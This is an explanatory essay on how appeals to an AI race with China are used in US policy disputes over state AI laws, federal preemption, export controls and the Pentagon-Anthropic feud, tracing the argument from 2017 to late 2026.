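# The Race with China as an Argument in Domestic Disputes over AI

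## What does the argument claim, and which terms does it rest on?

The China argument is that China's progress in AI is a reason to drop, settle or postpone a domestic dispute over AI. The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and Americans disagree about how to govern theirs. In these disputes, politicians, officials and companies often argue that the United States is in a race with China and cannot spare the time that a new rule or a long quarrel would take. Americans have used the argument against state laws, proposals to slow AI development, and a feud between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers.

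Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a compact example on 13 September 2026. Leaders of AI companies had been warning about the dangers of their own technology, and a group of House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the chamber's autumn recess until it passed safeguards. If Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, he told CNN, "we will lose the race to China", and that would threaten every American. He had another reason as well, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*: Congress needed more time to get the policy right. Only the first reason is the China argument. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

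1. China is close behind the United States in AI, or gaining on it.
2. It matters greatly which country leads.
3. The disputed rule or quarrel slows the United States down.
4. The harm from that delay is greater than the value of what the rule, or a party to the quarrel, is protecting.

Therefore Americans should drop the rule or end the quarrel.

Johnson asserted that regulating in haste would mean losing the race with China. He assumed that China was close and relied on the word "threat" to convey the importance of leading. He did not compare the harm of delay with the harm that safeguards might prevent.

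Other speakers have stated the parts of the argument he left out. President Trump stressed the importance of leading when he told reporters the same weekend that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration's *AI Action Plan* argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and gains the economic and security benefits. Democrats share this premise. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites his remark as a rare case of agreement between the parties. The comparison of harms appears almost word for word in a Pentagon strategy from January 2026. *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the strategy's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect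 alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to reliably do what people intend.

That comparison is easy to set up wrongly. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months, a testing rule costs its developers *d* months, and China's pace stays the same. The rule then shortens the lead from *L* to *L* − *d*. If *V* is the value of a lead of a given length and *B* is the benefit of the rule, the fourth premise amounts to

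*V*(*L*) − *V*(*L* − *d*) > *B*.

The left side is the value of the months lost, which may be much smaller than the value of leading at all. It is large if *d* is large enough for China to take the lead, or if some decisive capability is close and gives the first country to reach it a permanent advantage. So a person can believe that leading matters enormously and still think a particular rule is worth the months lost.

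Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, divides the argument differently. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a durable lead, that rules hold development back, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country more secure on balance. He thinks all three are false. The first matters because a lead that lasts only four months must bring enough benefit in that time to be worth having. The third is narrower than the comparison of harms above because it covers only security, while a rule may also protect children or consumers.

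### What "close behind" means

The race is usually about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The lead is the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because countries can compete in several ways at once. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to invent, to bring AI into national security work, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could be ahead in invention but behind in bringing AI into its economy.

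Frontier models require a great deal of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it for users. Legislators have used the amount of compute to define which companies they mean. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House in 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

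Washington has also tried to limit China's access to compute. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and these export controls also cover the equipment for making such chips. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes two ways around them, smuggling the chips into China and renting computing power in another country. The controls burden American business and were imposed because of China, so not every appeal to China is an appeal for fewer rules.

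A follower can save much of the compute needed to develop a model's abilities from scratch by using distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's replies to a very large number of questions. Developers routinely distill their own models, but they dispute whether others may do so without permission. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, as Arbel and Tokson recount. The American government has made similar accusations against half a dozen Chinese companies, and China's government calls them unfounded.

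Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. American officials and analysts cite Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, most often as evidence that China is catching up. TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington* places the best Chinese open-weight models just behind the top American systems, at a fraction of the cost.

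### The rules, and who makes them

The rules most often in dispute are safety standards, which require AI developers to take steps such as testing before release, undergoing outside audits, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. A typical bill, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He described it at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, are the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety.

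No single body decides American AI policy, which is a large part of why there is so much to quarrel about.

Congress could pass one AI law for the whole country, and it could also override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. So far it has passed no comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed softening this to floor preemption, in which a federal minimum replaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that a floor may leave companies with much the same patchwork of state laws they have now.

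The president directs federal agencies but cannot pass statutes. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with his policy. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections through the year.

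The agencies have their own powers. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and a centre set up under President Biden and kept on by Trump tests advanced models. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has asked for comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Pentagon chooses what to buy and which suppliers to use.

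In the meantime, states are passing their own AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law.

Courts decide whether any of these bodies has exceeded its powers, and they sometimes disagree. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier's products from defence work. The Pentagon had typically used the designation against firms with foreign ties, such as China's Huawei, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge in California blocked it in March. In April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case, let the designation stand (Hendrix, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026).

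### Rules and quarrels

People make the China argument in two forms. The first, the argument against rules, is that safety standards slow development when the country needs speed. Johnson's remark is an example, as is Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 statement that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Anyone who accepts this argument has a clear policy to follow, which is to drop the rule.

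The argument against infighting is that quarrels, gridlock and erratic government make the country lose time it cannot spare. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, reported much that supports it. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force warned military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the warning for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. China was perhaps months away from a similar model.

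Even if all of that did slow the United States down, it would not show who should have given way, because either side could have ended the dispute by yielding. The Pentagon wanted the company to yield. The department's January strategy called for models free of suppliers' usage restrictions, and in February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow every lawful use of its models or lose the business. Senior NSA officials pressed the opposite case, arguing that the department could not do without Mythos. A recently departed official told Sanger and colleagues that shutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Both sides appealed to military strength in arguing that the other should back down.

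The same thing happens in other disputes. Trump wants the states to yield because without one federal standard, he said in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "China will easily catch us". Fiefia sees Congress as the obstacle. He told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that it is gridlocked, so states should go ahead. Those in Washington who favour a harder line on China want the president to yield, because his administration has eased licensing for some chip exports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, blamed all three. In the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), he listed arbitrary decisions by the executive, a dysfunctional Congress and 1,800 state bills, all while China's open models advance.

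The two forms can even conflict. The Fox News op-ed *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) warned the United States not "to divide itself", and proposed to end the division with a clear national standard for the most powerful systems and federal testing before release. Someone who held that every safety standard slows AI development too much would have to reject that proposal, even though it is meant to end infighting.

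### How much is supposed to follow

Speakers also differ in how strong a conclusion they draw, and often do not say which one they mean.

In the mildest version of the argument, China's progress is one consideration among others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took roughly this position in September 2026, when he said that AI companies should answer for what they create and that it was important to stay ahead of China. Critics of the race can accept this version. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors who reject the metaphor of a race, grant that American superiority is useful "on the margin" and want regulators to weigh it as they would in any other industry.

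A stronger conclusion is that China's progress outweighs the case for a particular rule. Two days after his CNN interview, Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, but that companies could slow down by themselves if they wished, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). To support this kind of conclusion, a speaker needs to estimate how many months of delay the rule would cause and what it would prevent. A voluntary slowdown would also cause delay, so Johnson's objection to a moratorium must rest partly on who orders it, or on an expectation that companies left to themselves would slow down less.

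The strongest conclusion is that the race outweighs domestic disputes in general. Abiri attributes a version of it to supporters of deregulation, who hold that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Few people say this so directly, but Trump came close when he wrote of a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, since on that view any objection helps China, whatever its merits. The conclusion holds only if falling behind in the race would be worse than the domestic harm at issue for every rule and every dispute, including those nobody has examined yet. Arbel and Tokson object to moving from the mildest conclusion to this one, arguing that talk of a race turns marginal benefits into "categorical imperatives".

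### Why most of the evidence is American

Governments elsewhere reason in similar ways. Abiri describes the belief as worldwide but centred on the United States and China, each of which can cite the other as the reason to hurry. In September 2026 China's minister of state security called AI "the main battleground" of global competition. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks the Chinese side deeply suspects that talk of restraint is a trap to slow China down.

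The American record is much fuller, though. The United States has a lead, so its officials have more occasion to warn of losing it. Its institutions also argue in public, through hearings, lawsuits, executive orders and fifty state legislatures, all of which leave documents behind. A dispute between two Chinese ministries over the same question would be far harder for an outsider to follow. The difference therefore has little to do with who believes the argument most. It does mean that evidence about how much rules and infighting hold a country back comes mostly from one federal country with strong courts and private AI companies, and may not apply to countries with different systems.

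## How did China become an argument in American disputes over AI policy?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the field by 2030. Less than a year later, the head of Facebook cited Chinese competitors to senators who were thinking of regulating his company. Since then, people have brought up China in disputes over antitrust law, privacy, military budgets, chip exports, copyright and AI safety, often on both sides.

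### A Chinese plan and a Senate hearing

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) also openly lists China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few top researchers.

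American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer. In a sponsored piece in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

The plan also listed standards and regulations among the things developed countries were competing over. It called for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a fuller set by 2030, treating regulation as part of the effort to lead in AI. In Congress, by contrast, competition with China was first used prominently to argue against regulation.

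Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the Senate on 10 April 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and senators wanted to know why the company had not told those users. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, worried that Congress would over-regulate in response, and asked which new laws would help and which would not. In the transcript, CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg first said he could support the principles that companies should explain plainly how they use data and that users should control what they share. He then gave the example of face recognition. In the passage that VentureBeat quoted, he said companies should get special consent for it, but Americans still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

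Zuckerberg's remark was milder than its later reputation suggests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites it as a warning about consent requirements, although he had just endorsed such a requirement. A press photographer captured a blunter line in the notes he had brought, prepared in case a senator raised splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

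### Antitrust and privacy

Facebook kept making that argument. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said that Americans who worried about the power of their own technology companies also worried about Chinese ones, and realised that the Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". By 2021 the House was considering a package of antitrust bills. One would have made it much harder for the largest platforms to buy other firms, and another would have required them to share data and work with competing services.

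The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that now wants a single national AI standard, responded with a white paper on national security. The association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued that the merger limits would bind American firms but not foreign rivals, that data sharing could put American data in foreign hands, and that the package would undermine American leadership in technology. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making similar arguments. According to a 2023 account by the AI Now Institute, Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. None of the bills aimed at the big platforms became law, but they had many other opponents, and nobody has shown how many votes the appeal to China changed.

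The same reasoning appeared in the privacy debate in 2022, when an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive during a global AI race with China. This argument assumes that the law would burden American firms more than the Chinese government already burdens Chinese firms. AI Now's researchers think people who make it are wrong about China, which had been building up a body of data protection law and had taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. They do not claim that Chinese privacy law is adequate or well enforced, and some analysts read the antitrust cases as the state reasserting control over private business. Chinese firms do operate under rules, but that does not settle whether breaking up Facebook would have slowed American AI.

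President Biden took the opposite view from the trade group. In his July 2021 order on competition, he said the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition at home and abroad. AI Now calls this a clear refutation of the industry's logic. Biden's position is better described as a rival claim about what makes a country inventive, which the order presented as policy without evidence about AI.

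### Spending, chips and the Biden years

Meanwhile the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was using China to argue that Washington should do more. Congress had set up the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that without action the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade. The commissioners wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

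They got much of it. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later joined the White House and was one of several officials behind the chip controls. Schmidt and the commission's director continued their work through a privately funded group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Companies that sold AI to the military made the same case. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in 2022 his company received a $249 million Pentagon deal.

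After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every move these officials made was calculated "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". But the administration did not conclude that beating China required abandoning safety rules. It had ordered companies to report on the safety of their most powerful models. In his farewell address, which Abiri cites, Biden warned that AI could create new threats unless safeguards were in place, and also insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.

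In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Companies also took the argument to the public. Meta, Facebook's parent company, put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The figure comes from *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft that is hostile to the industry. The piece also reports that Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes AI regulation, said policymakers who had favoured rules would come round to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he mentioned China. He may have been boasting a little, but advocates rarely say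 which of their arguments work.

### From DeepSeek to the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On the same day DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and had needed far less compute than people in the industry thought necessary. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it, but its release made it easier to argue for deregulation afterwards.

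The day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and asked for a larger bipartisan effort on AI.

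*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, 2026) describes how American and Chinese officials drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1. The paper compares American government texts and Chinese state media with discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had built with reduced specifications so that it could legally sell it in China. The House committee on competition with China saw this as a leak in the export controls and asked whether other restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented it as proof that the controls had failed and had only pushed Chinese firms to innovate. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered R1 pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, while Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price.

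Liu and Widder conclude that the race is not a fact that all this commentary describes. Their comparison is not enough to show this, since two countries may compete hard and still disagree about what a chip is evidence of. They argue more convincingly that officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, which others then cite as proof of the race. After R1, some American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made building data centres more urgent, although they could as easily have concluded that the country needed fewer.

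In February Vice President JD Vance took the administration's case to an AI summit in Paris, where he urged other governments, especially European ones, to regulate lightly. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned against technology deals with authoritarian states. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. Vance was more explicit about China on another occasion, when he worried that an American pause for safety could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

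By then the White House was inviting comments on a national AI plan. In March, OpenAI and Google both used their submissions to ask for legal room to train models on copyrighted material without the owners' permission, which American authors, publishers and artists opposed. OpenAI argued that a broad reading of fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, was a matter of national security, as the AI Now Institute noted in its 2025 update. This argument brought China into a dispute over who should be paid for books. The plan, published in July, did not address copyright.

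*America's AI Action Plan* was subtitled *Winning the Race*, and its main stated goal was American dominance in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, and it also told officials to strike references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. That last change seems unlikely to save developers any time. The administration had objected to such language for years, and it used a document about beating China to have it removed.

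At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. At China's AI summit that month, Premier Li Qiang announced an international body to stop AI from becoming "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". Whelan's newspaper column, *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*, contrasts the two statements and concludes that Ireland should spend more.

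### Opposite conclusions from one premise

By mid-2025 hardly anyone in Washington disputed that China was a serious rival or that it mattered who led in AI. At a Senate hearing that May, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said that America had to beat China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz favored light regulation as the way to win, and he backed the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering.

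Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, shared Cruz's goal but disagreed about the means. Axios reported in June 2025 that Murphy wanted the jobs and political power that would come from dominating the AI market, and wanted the world to use American rather than Chinese standards. He thought the country would probably get neither if the industry had its way. He believed AI needed rules from the start, as railways and the internet had, and called the claim that regulation would lose the race a "fraud" by companies seeking profit. When he visited Silicon Valley that March, companies and investors told him that everything was worth it to beat China. He came away convinced that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly racing one another. These arguments don't show how regulation would help America win, and Murphy, like Cruz, would need evidence that his approach would do so.

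The export controls divide people in a similar way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Those who want freer sales also fear China. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls are driving other countries away from American technology, and predicts that China will supply them instead, with the help of the telecommunications networks and data centres it has already built abroad. Each position also suits a company's business, since tight controls keep compute from Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia a very large market.

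The administration took both sides. In the month it published the Action Plan, it also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, another chip with reduced specifications. That angered many of Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A few critics reject the shared goal. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, thinks that trying to hold China back risks conflict between the two countries and ruins the chance of a global agreement on AI safety.

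Cruz and Murphy can both accept the first two premises of the China argument word for word, as can Amodei and Nvidia. Each pair disagrees on the third, over what slows the United States down or speeds China up. That is a factual question about a particular rule or chip, and repeating that China is close does not resolve it.

### Who promotes the argument, and whether that matters

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, has made the fullest case that the race is a story some people tell for their own benefit. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025) he argued that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the core of his reasoning. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost all the people who promote the strong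 version of the story are Westerners, and it does not match how people in China describe their own AI development. He also argued that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investments, looser rules or influence. The race to artificial general intelligence that does exist, he wrote, is mostly between American companies, which is also what Murphy thought he had seen.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu and two colleagues followed this with a longer history, *When the Chips Are Down*. It traces how technology companies and investors used the race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the same research. She quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the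 word China to anything and you can get it done".

A history like Liu's is good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted. It is weaker evidence that the argument influenced Congress, which might have rejected the privacy bill and the platform bills anyway. It is also weak evidence of motive, and Liu grants that some of the people she describes are "true believers" with legitimate concerns. She includes her own side in the account, listing two research centres funded by Open Philanthropy among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. She also discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

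Ó hÉigeartaigh's comparison of what each country's leaders say also can't establish whether China is in fact racing, since leaders may say one thing and do another. Arguments about domestic rules cite foreign rivals outside the West too. China's 2017 plan did so, and concluded that competition made better regulations and standards urgent. European leaders, whose rivals include the United States, have gone the other way. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion of investment in French AI and said that Europe would simplify its rules to get back in step with the rest of the world.

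People who make the China argument can fairly reply to this research that a claim isn't false just because the speaker has an interest in it, as Nvidia's engineers do when they say that their chips are fast. A speaker's interest is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, but the claim should still be judged on that evidence. Many of those who worry about China also gain nothing from lighter regulation, including Schumer, Murphy and the Biden officials who told reporters that they thought about little else. Liu would answer that industry money and industry people had helped to form those officials' views. That may explain why the officials hold the belief, but the belief could still be correct.

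A better sign of opportunism is a claim that changes when the speaker's interests change but the evidence doesn't. Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to get Facebook into China, two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors. Murphy complained that Altman and other executives used to tour the Capitol embracing regulation but backed away from it once Trump returned. But Trump returned to office on the day R1 was released, so an executive who changed his mind that winter could have been responding to either.

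In a Brookings discussion on whether there is a race at all, the analyst Edelman said that Americans rely on the idea too much because it is simple, and that people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, goes further in treating the belief as sincere. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes it mostly to anxiety. On her recent trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead. When she asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer. Exposing the lobbyists would do little to ease such a fear. If she is right, a larger lead would not help much either, because people who are afraid of losing a lead tend to find new reasons to think it is about to vanish.

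## What part has China played in the fight over state AI laws?

Since the spring of 2025, Republican leaders have been trying to stop states from regulating AI, arguing at most stages that state rules would let China catch up. This argument against rules has been tested for longer in this dispute than in any other domestic one. By early December 2026 the effort had produced a presidential order, a White House blueprint and several bills, but no statute.

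### The ten-year moratorium

The attempt to block state AI laws began with President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which the House passed with a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but its provisions must directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state would have to give up regulating AI for ten years to get a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk.

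Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He also argued that Democratic states would force left-wing views on chatbots. He cited the 1990s as a precedent, when the United States regulated the internet lightly, Europe regulated it heavily, and American companies came out far ahead. That comparison concerns how strict the rules were and offers little evidence on whether the federal government or the states should write them.

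His allies relied on the argument about China less than he did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects statements from eleven supporters of the moratorium. Only one, a start-up lobby called the American Innovators Network, mentioned China, though several others spoke of American leadership or a global race. Four complained about the burden on start-ups or small businesses.

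Both sides campaigned. The American Edge Project, which Meta had funded, said that a state-by-state system would slow the country in its race with China, and the American Innovators Network sent targeted emails, calls and texts. On the other side, the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservative viewers that Cruz himself, among others, had once warned about superhuman AI "going rogue".

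Few opponents disputed that China was a threat. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote that he recognised the risk of Chinese competition, but that the moratorium's broad definitions endangered laws such as his state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of artists' voices. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called innovation vital but said that free trade agreements had also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people". Both men agreed that leading in AI mattered, but denied that it outweighed what the states were protecting. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected to taking any power from the states. Inside Privacy listed 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

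Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the opposition in the Senate. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause that would exempt some laws protecting children and performers, but she then backed out. Critics had noticed that the pause could still block exempt laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her explanation that the wording could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell moved to strike the whole provision, and early on 1 July the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1.

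Cruz was one of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium. He had already blamed its collapse on several parties, including China, that he said "hated the moratorium". Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the Republican governors.

The margin exaggerates how badly the China argument did. Most of the 47 Democrats already opposed the moratorium, so a handful of Republicans could defeat it. Once Blackburn left the deal, its remaining supporters had little reason to hold up a tax bill they wanted. Cruz thought the compromise would have passed easily with her support. The vote does show that the warning about a gift to China was not enough to keep the few Republicans he needed.

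### The defence bill and the executive order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws. Trump asked them to put it in the annual National Defense Authorization Act or pass it separately, so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". A defence bill seemed better suited to a national security argument. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a powerful coalition of technology companies behind the attempt, with support from David Sacks, the White House's AI chief.

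The provision failed without a vote. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, a case for preemption in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that Greene and two other House Republicans, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, regarded the provision as federal overreach. An appeal to China doesn't answer their objection, since a person can want to beat China and still think that the Constitution leaves the matter to the states.

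In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Autumn Dorsey (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that the race with China matters but argued that overriding state AI laws with nothing to replace them would slow adoption and help China. In her view, the race depends on how many people use AI as well as on who builds it first. China's government can order people to use AI, while Americans have to be persuaded, and only 39% of Americans see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of people in China. Surveys also found that most people would trust AI more if laws governed it.

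This argument challenges the third premise, that rules slow the country down, and it is stronger for the race to adopt AI than for the race to build frontier models. A testing rule could delay a frontier model by a month and still speed up the spread of AI through hospitals and small firms. However, Dorsey's evidence is about attitudes, and people who tell a pollster that regulation would reassure them may not change their habits when a law passes. She also did not oppose a single national rule, but wanted Congress to pass federal standards before preempting the state laws that conflicted with them.

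On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order does not name China, but Trump did in remarks included in the accompanying fact sheet, where the White House also complained of restrictions that foreign competitors do not face.

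The order lists three objections to state laws. First, the laws differ from state to state, which makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Second, some of them force ideological bias into models; the order's example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Third, some reach beyond the state's borders. The objection about bias does not depend on competition with China.

Besides creating the task force to sue states, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" state laws. States on the list could lose the broadband money left over after construction, which Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act* puts at $21 billion for all states and territories. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The law the White House drafted for Congress was to leave alone state laws on child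 safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, evidently because of what the administration had learned over the summer.

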